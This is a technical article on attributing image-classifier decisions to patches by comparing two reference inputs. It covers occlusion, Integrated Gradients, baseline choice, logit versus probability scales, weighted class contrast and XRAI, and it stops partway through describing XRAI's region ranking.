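# Contrastive attribution for image patches using two reference inputs

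## How a patch is scored, and why a reference is needed

Contrastive attribution with two reference inputs is a family of methods for explaining what an image classifier does with a single image. Each method divides the image into patches and scores each patch for its effect on one class, such as "killer whale", by comparing the classifier's output under two reference inputs. A patch, or region, is a connected part of the image, often one square of a grid. A reference input, which many papers call a baseline, is the image or piece of image content against which the method compares a patch. The name does not refer to one standard method. The published methods differ in which two references they use and in whether they subtract the resulting scores, add them or use them separately. All of them developed from older methods that use one reference.

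An image classifier is a function, in practice nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns one raw score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes, so a patch can greatly affect a class's probability without affecting its logit. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 0.67. If covering a patch lowers the second logit from 1 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the first class's probability rises to 0.79. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the logit as the quantity to explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the main attribution methods into one notation,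 and they ask researchers to state when they use something else.

An attribution method gives each patch $P$ a score for one class on one image. There are no known correct scores to check these against, which Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls the big issue with all of these methods. The meaning of a score depends entirely on how it is defined.

### Occlusion and the gradient

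The most direct approach is to cover the patch and see what happens. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this in 2014 by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In the current notation, write $x_{P \leftarrow r}$ for the image $x$ with patch $P$ replaced by content from a reference $r$. The occlusion score is

$$\text{Occ}_P(x; r) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{P \leftarrow r})$$

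If the logit for "ostrich" is 12 and falls to 9 when grey covers the head, the head scores 3. The method doesn't need access to the network's internals. It runs the network once on the intact image and once for each covered patch, so a 14-by-14 grid takes 197 runs.

Occlusion removes one patch at a time and leaves the rest in place, so its scores can mislead when patches interact. Take a toy classifier that multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point $(1, 1)$ with zero as the reference. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1. The scores sum to 2, although removing both inputs also lowers the output by only 1. If the classifier instead outputs the larger of the two inputs, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0 and the scores account for none of the output.

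The gradient can score a patch without covering it. It is the rate at which the logit changes for a very small change in one pixel, $\partial f_c(x) / \partial x_i$, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. A patch's score can be the sum of its pixels' gradients or of their absolute values. The formula contains no reference. However, the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, where networks are often flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the simple example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is exactly zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey use a smooth version, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. This function climbs by 0.993 between 0 and 1, but its slope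 at 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient makes a feature that accounts for nearly the entire output look irrelevant.

Researchers call this saturation, and it also occurs in real networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded photographs in from a reference image and recorded the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The output for the correct class rose sharply while the picture was still faint and then hardly changed, so most of the change that a gradient method is meant to measure happened long before the picture reached full strength.

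### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to collect the gradients along that whole fade instead of reading them off at the end. Their method, Integrated Gradients (IG), takes a straight line from a reference image $x'$ to the image $x$, averages the gradient at every point of the line, and multiplies the average by the amount each pixel has changed:

$$\text{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

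Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image. With a reference of 0, the integral for Sarpong and Commey's saturating function is the full 0.993.

The scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x; x') = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

This property is called completeness. To prove it, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at position $\alpha$ on the line. The total change $g(1) - g(0)$ is the integral of the slope $g'(\alpha)$. By the chain rule, that slope is a sum with one term per pixel, the pixel's change $x_i - x'_i$ times the gradient for that pixel. Integrating each term gives that pixel's IG score, so the scores sum to the total change. If a patch's score is the sum over its pixels, and the patches cover the image without overlapping, the patch scores also sum to the total. Occlusion scores need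 not. On the product $x_1 x_2$, occlusion assigned 2 units of credit for a change of 1, while IG with a zero reference assigns one half to each input.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the correct total. They recommended checking the sum against completeness and adding steps if the two don't match closely enough. This check detects numerical errors, but it doesn't test whether $x'$ was a sensible choice.

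### Prediction Difference Analysis

A grey square is a crude way to remove part of a picture, since it puts a grey square into the picture. In the same year as IG, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, refined occlusion on this point. Their method, Prediction Difference Analysis, builds on a 2008 technique by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko and treats the patch as unknown. It draws several plausible contents for the patch from a statistical model of the pixels around it, runs the classifier on each altered image $x^{(s)}$, and averages the resulting probabilities:

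$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus P}) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(c \mid x^{(s)})$$

The left-hand side stands for the probability of class $c$ with patch $P$ unknown. The method then compares this with the probability for the intact image, on a scale of log-odds:

$$\text{WE}_P(c \mid x) = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus P})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus P})}$$

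WE, short for weight of evidence, is positive when the classifier is less confident in the class without the patch, which means that the patch counted in favour of the class. It is negative when the classifier is more confident without the patch, which means that the patch counted against the class. If removing the patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the patch scores +2. If removing it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the odds rise from 4 to 9 and the patch scores about −1.2.

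For their ImageNet experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues typically used patches of 10 by 10 pixels inside a surrounding window of 14 by 14. They modeled nearby pixels with a multivariate normal distribution and drew 10 samples per patch. The patches overlapped, and each pixel received the average score of all the patches that contained it. One image took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network. In a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified as a cockatoo, the bird's face scored positive and parts of its body scored negative. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the white body counted as evidence for the network's second-ranked class, white wolf.

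That example depends on softmax, and they also tested what happens without it. For an image of an elephant, the top three classes were three kinds of elephant. Maps computed from the logits looked much alike for all three, since the same features identify any elephant. Maps computed from the softmax probabilities differed, and showed that the ears decided which kind the classifier chose. Both sets of maps are valid, since the logit maps show what supports a class taken alone and the probability maps show what favours it over its rivals.

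The sampling also changes what a score means, because a patch now scores high only if it matters to the class and is hard to guess from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues count this as an advantage, and their maps did concentrate more tightly on the object than maps made with patches taken from other photographs. But if the patch is a square in the middle of a blue sky, the sampling model will fill it with more blue sky, and the classifier's output will barely change. The patch will then score near zero even if the classifier relies on sky to recognise balloons. Realistic inpainting has the same problem to a greater degree.

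### What a black reference hides

IG has a more drastic version of this problem. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the IG score into two factors, the distance between the pixel and its reference value and the accumulated gradients along the path. The score is the product of the two, so it is zero whenever the distance is zero, however large the gradients. With a black reference image, the usual choice when Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method, every black pixel scores exactly zero.

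Sturmfels and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a killer whale, where IG with a black reference leaves out the black parts of the animal. In their medical analogy, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a blood sugar of 0. With an all-zero reference, IG gives this patient's blood sugar no importance, although the value would be fatal. Choosing another reference colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour, so a white reference gives white pixels no importance. Occlusion has a milder form of this weakness. Covering a wholly black patch with a black square doesn't change the image, so the patch scores zero, but a patch with even a little detail can still get a nonzero score.

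A score of zero for a black pixel can be defended if black means that a feature is missing, because a method should not credit missing features. Sturmfels and colleagues grant that this is central to what a reference is for. But in a photograph of a killer whale, black pixels show the whale's skin, so the defence fails.

Each replacement they tried had its own flaw. An image with every pixel as far as possible from the original's never matches the original, but it carries so much information about it that it hardly counts as an absence. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance and leaves specks in the map, though averaging over many noise images reduces them.

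### A black image is not neutral

The case for black rested on a second claim. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a reference at which the network's prediction is neutral and the score for the class is near zero, and they held that a black image meets both conditions. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, fed an all-black image to VGG19, another ImageNet network. A classifier with no idea what it is looking at should give each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001. VGG19 gave these instead:

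| Class | Probability for an all-black image | Multiple of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick | 0.076 | 76 |
| Nematode | 0.057 | 57 |
| Digital clock | 0.03 | 30 |

Lerma and Lucas also give 0.76 as the top of the range in the same sentence. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.076, since they name matchstick as the most probable class and a class at 0.76 would be more probable.

The original claim is partly right. The other 997 classes share the remaining 0.837, less than 0.001 each on average, so the score at black is near zero for most classes. But black is not neutral between classes. A black image already scores higher for "matchstick" than for most classes, so an explanation of "matchstick" against a black reference credits the patches only with the rest of the score.

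Lerma and Lucas then adjusted the black image until VGG19's output was close to even, with every class probability between 0.0001 and 0.0036. The adjusted image still looked black, because its pixel values ran from −5 to about 5 on a scale that normally goes from 0 to 255. Their own method is a relative of IG that works on a hidden layer of the network, and its maps hardly changed on the one photograph they show. The adjustment also wouldn't help with the killer whale, because its black skin would still be within a few units of the reference.

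Noise, which Sundararajan and colleagues named as another image with no signal, is no better a reference than black. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports how four ImageNet networks classified 1,000 images of pure Gaussian noise, matched to the dataset in mean and variance. VGG16 classified 98.9% of them as doormats, DenseNet121 classified 93.6% as prayer rugs, and BN-Inception classified 99.3% as chain mail. ResNet50's predictions were more varied, but it still classified 78.8% as window screens.

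Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, repeated this kind of test with images consisting only of one common fill, and for most fills the model confidently predicted some class. They conclude that an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to a network, and that what counts as empty differs between networks. When they searched for images that bring a network's last internal layer to zero, the results were visibly different across nine models.

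### One reference, one question

One response is to keep looking for the right neutral image. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a proposal to define "no information" as maximum entropy in the model's output, which is the even split that Lerma and Lucas aimed for. The other response is to give up on neutrality. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) points out that an object detector's output on an all-black image breaks the near-zero rule, and drops the rule. On this view, any image can serve as the reference, because the scores explain only the difference between the scored image and the reference. Sarpong and Commey similarly consider dependence on the reference a fault only when researchers fail to state their choice, or when they present the result as the one true attribution.

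The second response seems sounder, partly because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A logit of zero therefore has no special meaning, and "near zero" cannot identify a neutral image. Sarpong and Commey also give an example that needs no neutral point. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the reference $(0, 0)$ splits the credit evenly, while the reference $(1, 0)$ gives all of it to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs between the two points. Both attributions are correct, since each measures the change from a different reference.

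The choice of reference matters more in some experiments than in others. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three references for IG on 500 ImageNet images with the network ResNet18. On a benchmark called DiffID, where higher is better, IG scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304, almost twice the lowest score, with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which follows a different path from reference to image, varied by only 0.03 across the three. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve references on a variant of IG and finds that none is consistently best and that their effects depend on the network. Swapping one constant colour for another made little difference to its scores. But these averages are a poor guide to a single image such as the killer whale,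 because a black and a white reference can earn the same mean score over a test set while each misses different pixels in every image.

A single map also does not show which pixels it has missed. IG with a black reference gives the whale's black back a score of zero whether the classifier ignores the back or depends on it heavily. Completeness does not reveal the difference, because the scores sum to the correct total in both cases, with the other pixels receiving all the credit. Telling the two cases apart requires scoring the same patch again with a reference that is not black there. A pixel that matches the black reference cannot also match the second one, so the formula does not force its second score to zero.

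## Comparing two references: the formula and its relation to occlusion and gradients

Scoring the same patch against a second reference produces a second number, and a method must then combine the two numbers or report both. The simplest combination is a difference. Put the content of reference $a$ in patch $P$ and record the probability of class $c$, do the same with reference $b$, and subtract:

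$$D_P(x; a, b) = p_c(x_{P \leftarrow b}) - p_c(x_{P \leftarrow a})$$

If $D$ is positive, the classifier gives the class a higher probability with $b$ in the patch than with $a$. Swapping the references reverses the sign. The formula gives a common form to published methods that each use their own notation. The results below on cancellation and averaged gradients follow from it in a few lines, but they do not appear in this form in the papers cited here.

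### The original patch cancels

Write the occlusion score with the probability in place of the logit, so that $\text{Occ}_P(x; r) = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{P \leftarrow r})$. Then subtract the score against $b$ from the score against $a$:

$$\text{Occ}_P(x; a) - \text{Occ}_P(x; b) = \big[p_c(x) - p_c(x_{P \leftarrow a})\big] - \big[p_c(x) - p_c(x_{P \leftarrow b})\big] = D_P(x; a, b)$$

The output for the original image, $p_c(x)$, cancels when one occlusion score is subtracted from the other. Suppose a classifier gives "killer whale" a probability of 0.80 for a photograph, 0.78 when a patch is replaced with black and 0.30 when it is replaced with white. The occlusion scores are 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 for black and 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for white. $D$ from black to white is 0.02 − 0.50 = −0.48, which equals the difference between the two occluded outputs, 0.30 − 0.78.

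$D$ therefore depends on the patch's surroundings and the two references, but not on what the patch shows. Two photographs that are identical outside the patch get the same $D$, even if one has a fin there and the other has open water. The score measures how strongly the classifier responds to a change from $a$ to $b$ at that place in that scene, so it cannot show whether the fin helped the classifier recognise a killer whale.

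This holds only if the references are independent of the patch. A blurred copy of the patch retains some of its content, so the comparison still depends on the original. A reference drawn from the surrounding pixels, as in Prediction Difference Analysis, preserves the cancellation.

Ordinary occlusion is the special case where $b$ is the patch's own content, so $x_{P \leftarrow b}$ is the original image and $D$ equals $\text{Occ}_P(x; a)$.

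The formula can also give a nonzero score to a patch that matches a black reference. Occlusion against black scores the whale's black back zero, but $D$ from black to white is the probability with a white back minus the probability for the original photograph, which can be large. $D$ therefore doesn't satisfy a rule that many attribution methods do, which Sarpong and Commey list as missingness: a feature that equals its reference value must score zero. $D$ is guaranteed to be zero only where $a$ and $b$ are the same, so a patch that equals $a$ can have a large $D$.

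A drawback is that $D$ never uses the classifier's output for the original photograph. Occlusion compares a natural image with an altered one, while $D$ usually compares two altered images. If black and white squares both make the photograph unlike anything in the training data, the whole score depends on how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar images.

Adding the two occlusion scores keeps the original in the formula:

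$$S_P(x; a, b) = \text{Occ}_P(x; a) + \text{Occ}_P(x; b) = 2p_c(x) - p_c(x_{P \leftarrow a}) - p_c(x_{P \leftarrow b})$$

Half of $S$ is the gap between the original's probability and the average probability under the two references. $S$ and $D$ together determine the separate scores, since $\text{Occ}_P(x; a) = (S + D)/2$ and $\text{Occ}_P(x; b) = (S - D)/2$. A map of only $S$ or only $D$ discards half of that information.

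### An averaged gradient

To connect $D$ with the gradient, fade the patch from $a$ to $b$ and hold the rest of the image fixed. At position $\alpha$ of the fade, the patch contains $a + \alpha(b - a)$. Call the resulting image $x_\alpha$. The chain-rule argument that proves completeness for Integrated Gradients (IG) then gives

$$D_P(x; a, b) = \sum_{i \in P} (b_i - a_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_c(x_\alpha)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

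Each pixel contributes its gradient, averaged along the straight line from $a$ to $b$, times the difference between the two references at that pixel. This is IG with $x_{P \leftarrow a}$ as the reference and $x_{P \leftarrow b}$ as the image. Pixels outside the patch are the same in both images, so they contribute nothing.

The identity also shows why a second reference helps with black pixels. IG multiplies by the distance between the pixel and the reference, so a black pixel scores zero against a black reference. In $D$, this factor is the distance between the two references. With black and white references, it equals the full brightness range for every pixel of any photograph.

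The fade does not have to follow a straight line. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses a path that introduces broad structure before fine detail. By the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals, its scores still sum to the correct total, and every path from $a$ to $b$ gives the same $D$ for the whole patch. Only the split among the pixels inside the patch depends on the path. Reporting one $D$ per patch therefore does not require choosing a path, as IG does.

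When the references are very close together, the gradient barely changes between them and averaging makes no difference. If $b = a + \varepsilon v$ for a small step $\varepsilon$ in direction $v$, then

$$D_P(x; a, a + \varepsilon v) \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i \in P} v_i \frac{\partial p_c(x_{P \leftarrow a})}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum is a directional derivative, the rate at which the probability changes as the patch moves in direction $v$. If both references also approach the patch's original content, the sum becomes the directional derivative at the original image. In this case the original content affects the result again, because the references depend on it.

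For a patch with a single brightness value, $D/(b - a)$ is the slope of a secant, the straight line through two points on the curve of probability against brightness, while the gradient is the slope of the tangent at one point. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) build an attribution method for language models from secant slopes. They run the model on a prompt and on a copy with some words masked, then pass secant slopes backward through each operation of the network, where ordinary backpropagation would pass derivatives, so that the scores sum exactly to the measured change in the output's log-probability. Where an internal value is the same in both runs, they use the derivative, which is the limit of the secant slope.

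### A worked example

Suppose a patch has one brightness $r$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the surroundings are fixed. The classifier's probability for the class is

$$p(r) = \text{sigmoid}(4r - 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4r - 2)}}$$

This gives 0.119 for black, 0.5 for mid-grey and 0.881 for white. The table compares a mid-grey patch with a light patch of brightness 0.9.

| Quantity | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ | What it measures |
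|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion against black | 0.381 | 0.713 | How far the probability falls if the patch turns black |
| Occlusion against white | −0.381 | −0.049 | How far it falls if the patch turns white (here it rises) |
| Sum of the two, $S$ | 0 | 0.664 | Twice the original's lead over the average of black and white |
| Difference, $D$ | 0.762 | 0.762 | How far it rises when the patch goes from black to white |
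| Gradient | 1.0 | 0.559 | The rate at which it rises for a very slight brightening |

$D$ is the same in both columns, as the cancellation result requires. It is also the average gradient over the whole range, since the references are one unit apart. The gradient rises from 0.42 at black to 1.0 at mid-grey and falls back to 0.42 at white, averaging 0.762.

The sum is zero for the mid-grey patch because the black reference lowers the probability by exactly as much as the white reference raises it. A map of $S$ would leave this patch blank, even though the classifier responds strongly to it. The blank is easy to misread as a lack of response.

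$D$ fails in the opposite case. Suppose a classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 when the patch is mid-grey and 0.1 when it is black or white. For a mid-grey patch, both occlusion scores are 0.8 and $S$ is 1.6. But $D$ is zero, because the gradient is positive between black and mid-grey and negative between mid-grey and white, and the two halves cancel. A zero $D$ therefore shows only that the two references have the same effect. To tell whether the patch affects the classifier's output, we need a different pair of references or the two occlusion scores reported separately.

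### Probability, logit or log-odds

The formula for $D$ works with any output, and the choice can change its size and even its sign. Besides the probability and the logit there are two common options, the log-probability $\ln p_c$ and the log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = f_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{f_k}$$

Probabilities saturate, so when the rest of the image already puts a class's probability near 0 or 1, even strong evidence in one patch hardly changes it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) illustrates this with a medical triage note that contains two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in log-odds, centred on even odds, would take the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

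In the brightness example, suppose that the surroundings favour the class more strongly and add 4 to the log-odds, which makes them $4r + 2$. The patch works exactly as before, but $D$ from black to white changes on two of the four scales:

| Output | $D$, original surroundings | $D$, supportive surroundings | Saturates near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.762 | 0.117 | 0 and 1 |
| Log-probability | 2.00 | 0.12 | 1 |
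| Log-odds | 4.00 | 4.00 | Neither |
| Logit | 4, 2 or −1 | 4, 2 or −1 | Neither |

The logit has three possible values because the probabilities do not determine it. With two classes, the log-odds are the first logit minus the second, so the pairs $(4r - 2,\ 0)$, $(2r - 1,\ 1 - 2r)$ and $(-r - 2,\ -5r)$ all give the same probabilities at every brightness $r$. From black to white, the first logit rises by 4 in the first pair, rises by 2 in the second and falls by 1 in the third. In the third pair, a brighter patch makes the first class more probable even though its logit falls, because the second class's logit falls faster.

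Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove that adding the same shift $t(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities and their gradients unchanged but can change the gradients of the logits by any amount. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that give identical probabilities near an image but have very different logit maps. Taking the difference between two references cancels $t$ if it is constant. If $t$ varies with the image, $D$ on the logit scale contains the extra term $t(x_{P \leftarrow b}) - t(x_{P \leftarrow a})$.

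*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the raw logit the language model GPT-2 assigns to a target word is around −100. This offset is arbitrary, but an attribution method applied to the raw logit would try to explain it. The paper instead explains the logit minus the average over the vocabulary or, when the target word has a natural rival, the difference between the two words' logits. For the same reason, it tests its attributions by tracking the target word's probability.

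Researchers disagree about whether to use the logit, the probability or the log-probability. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifiers that combine several kinds of input, uses the class logit because the gradient of the log-probability approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities because the training loss depends on the logits of all classes but only on the correct class's probability. They make an exception for methods that use the gradient at a single point, because saturation affects those methods most. They also suggest the log-probability, although in their preliminary tests its maps rarely looked different from those for the probability.

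Log-odds avoid both problems. They depend only on the probability, so a shift common to all logits has no effect, and they do not flatten out near 0 or 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this argument for the related task of tracing a language model's output to its training examples, and shows that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not approach zero, however confident the model is.

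However, log-odds can make a trivial change look important. A patch that raises a class's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6 to the log-odds, more than the black-to-white change in the example, but the class remains extremely unlikely. Log-odds still seem the best default for comparing the evidence in different patches. Printing the two probabilities beside them shows whether the prediction changed meaningfully.

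An attribution map is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which output it explains. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists the explained output first among five things that an attribution should specify. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, count the explained output among the factors that make comparisons between methods unreliable.

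### Two references are not two classes

A two-reference score measures how the model's output for one class, such as "killer whale", changes when a patch goes from black to white. This differs from class contrast, which compares classes on the same image to find which patches favour "killer whale" over "great white shark". A method can use either comparison, both or neither.

The two are easy to confuse because every gradient of a softmax probability already contains a class contrast. To see this, start from $\ln p_c = f_c - \ln \sum_k e^{f_k}$, differentiate with respect to a pixel and multiply by $p_c$:

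$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

The sum is an average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Lerma and Lucas derive the same expression and point out that if a pixel affects every logit equally, its probability gradient is zero, however large its logit gradients are. Since the average includes class $c$ itself, moving that term out of the sum leaves a comparison with the rivals alone:

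$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c(1 - p_c) \left( \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial x_i} \right), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{f_s}}{\sum_{k \neq c} e^{f_k}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ sum to one, and the most probable rival classes get the largest weights. The bracketed term is the gradient of the log-odds, so the probability map and the log-odds map differ only by the factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$, which is the same for every pixel.

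Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, and a pixel raises the first logit at a rate of 1, the second at a rate of 2 and the third not at all. The logit gradient for the first class is +1, so the pixel counts as evidence for that class taken alone. The other two classes have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the weighted average of their logit gradients is 1.46 and the bracket is 1 − 1.46 = −0.46. Multiplying by $p_c(1 - p_c) = 0.223$ gives a probability gradient of −0.10, which is negative because the pixel raises the second logit faster than the first.

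The same subtraction occurs when the references are far apart. Liang and colleagues prove an exact version for the log-probability:

$$\Delta \ln p_c = \Delta f_c - \sum_k w_k\, \Delta f_k$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change from one input to the other. The weights $w_k$ sum to one, and each is proportional to the logarithmic mean of class $k$'s two probabilities. This mean is the difference between the probabilities divided by the difference between their logarithms. In the brightness example with logits $(4r - 2,\ 0)$, the two classes swap probabilities between black and white, so each has a weight of one half. The first class's log-probability therefore changes by $4 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4 = 2$, as in the table above. A two-reference score computed from probabilities or log-probabilities thus compares classes as well as references, while a score computed from a single logit compares only references.

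### Weighted contrast and its reproduction

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, turned the bracket into a method, which they call weighted contrast. Their starting point is that people who ask why an image belongs to a class usually want to know why it does not belong to another one. If $\phi^c$ is an existing attribution map for the logit of class $c$, their map is

$$\phi^c_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^c - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \phi^s$$

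They prove that for gradient maps this is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability directly. They extend the result to several related methods, including Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. One backward pass from the probability therefore replaces computing a separate map for every class.

Two earlier forms of class contrast lose information. Subtracting the plain average over all rivals changes little, because in a bird dataset with 200 species most rivals are irrelevant and dilute the effect of the few that matter. Subtracting only the strongest rival makes the maps for the top two classes exact negatives of each other and ignores the third class. For one photograph, Wang and Wang's map showed that the bird's head supported the third-ranked class, shiny cowbird, more than the first, groove-billed ani, but the strongest-rival map did not show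 this.

An ImageNet experiment tested the idea by changing the pixels of 50,000 images very slightly in the direction indicated by each kind of map and recording how nine networks responded. Weighted contrast increased the target class's probability and the accuracy the most. Changes in the logit did not track either measure.

They also blurred parts of images from five datasets of similar-looking classes. In these tests they kept only the pixels that scored positive for a class, or only those that scored negative, and measured the probability of that class relative to the other member of the top two. They used only images in which the second class had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on the bird dataset with their own code. The table gives the average relative probability of the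 second-ranked class, with Grad-CAM maps and blurring:

| Pixels kept | Map | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| Positive only | Logit | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| Positive only | Weighted contrast | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Negative only | Logit | 0.418 | 0.402 |
| Negative only | Weighted contrast | 0.137 | 0.199 |

The logit map gets the negative pixels wrong. Keeping only the pixels it marks as counting against a class makes that class more probable relative to its rival. In Wang and Wang's run, this helped the class slightly more than keeping only the pixels marked in its favour. When two bird classes look similar, the logit map for one of them mostly marks the bird, which supports both classes. The class-sensitivity test CASE, described later, tests for this fault.

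Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numerical results but could not produce heatmaps that looked like the published ones. Theirs had much larger negative areas, and in every example they selected, the ordinary Grad-CAM map was more negative than positive, which contradicts a claim in the original paper's appendix. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but they could not confirm this because the original paper does not describe its procedure. They also found errors in the equation for the pixel-nudging test. The original authors told them that the nudges had been three times as large as the paper stated.

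Their more serious objection is that every test judges a map by what happens to the class probability, which is what weighted contrast explains. It would be surprising if a map of the logit did better. The experiments are good evidence that logit maps and probability maps differ and that only the probability map separates similar classes, but weak evidence that weighted contrast is the better explanation in general. Wang and Wang say that the choice depends on what the user needs, and they found that logit maps locate the object better. They also warn that popular software, including Captum and TorchRay, often applies methods designed for probabilities to logits, so users may not know which kind of map they have.

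The benefit also shrinks when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on images whose second most likely class had a probability below 0.1. The top class's probability averaged 0.985 on these images. When they kept only the positive pixels, that average was 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with weighted contrast. When they kept only the negative pixels, the averages still differed, at 0.442 and 0.351 respectively.

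A map computed from the probability can disappear when the network is extremely confident. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, independently proves that a Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps, and gives one example where the probability map works better than the logit map and one where it fails. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, and the probability map does not. In a photograph that ResNet-18 classifies as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map fails because the factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$ is practically zero.

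Cai keeps the map from vanishing by explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability. But the raw logit makes the map depend again on shifts common to all classes. The log-odds would keep the contrast between classes and avoid both problems, provided the program computes them from the logits. If it computes them from the probability, single precision rounds the axolotl's probability to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite.

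## Black and white references: XRAI

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) runs Integrated Gradients (IG) from both a black and a white reference so that black pixels can also receive scores. It adds the two results and uses the combined scores to rank whole regions of the image. The paper's example is a photograph of a black beetle. With only the black reference, IG gives scores to the bright background but none to the centre of the beetle. Adding the white reference gives scores to both dark and bright pixels.

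The white reference works on the beetle because its shell is black, which is as far from white as a pixel can be. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, a black pixel's score is its difference from the white reference, 0 − 1 = −1, multiplied by an average gradient. If brightening the shell makes "beetle" less probable, that gradient is negative and the score is positive, so the shell counts in favour of the class.

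### From pixels to ranked regions

XRAI explains a class's softmax probability. It ranks regions because the scores of single pixels can be unreliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy two-pixel classifier. Its output is 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and a random value of at most 0.5 at every other grid point. A small change in either pixel sharply lowers the output from its peak, so both pixels matter equally there. Yet for some of these random functions, IG gives one pixel a score of zero because the fade from the reference passes through the random values far from the peak. The sum of the two scores doesn't have this problem because completeness determines it.

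XRAI first divides the image into segments with a standard algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. To avoid depending on one setting, it runs the algorithm six times at different scales and drops segments smaller than 20 pixels. The segments therefore overlap heavily, with a total area about six times that of the image. XRAI then widens each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges around it, since the scores on the two sides of a thin edge usually belong together.

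Separately, XRAI computes the IG scores from black and from white and combines them into one map $A$. It starts with an empty mask $M$ and calculates a gain for every segment $s$:

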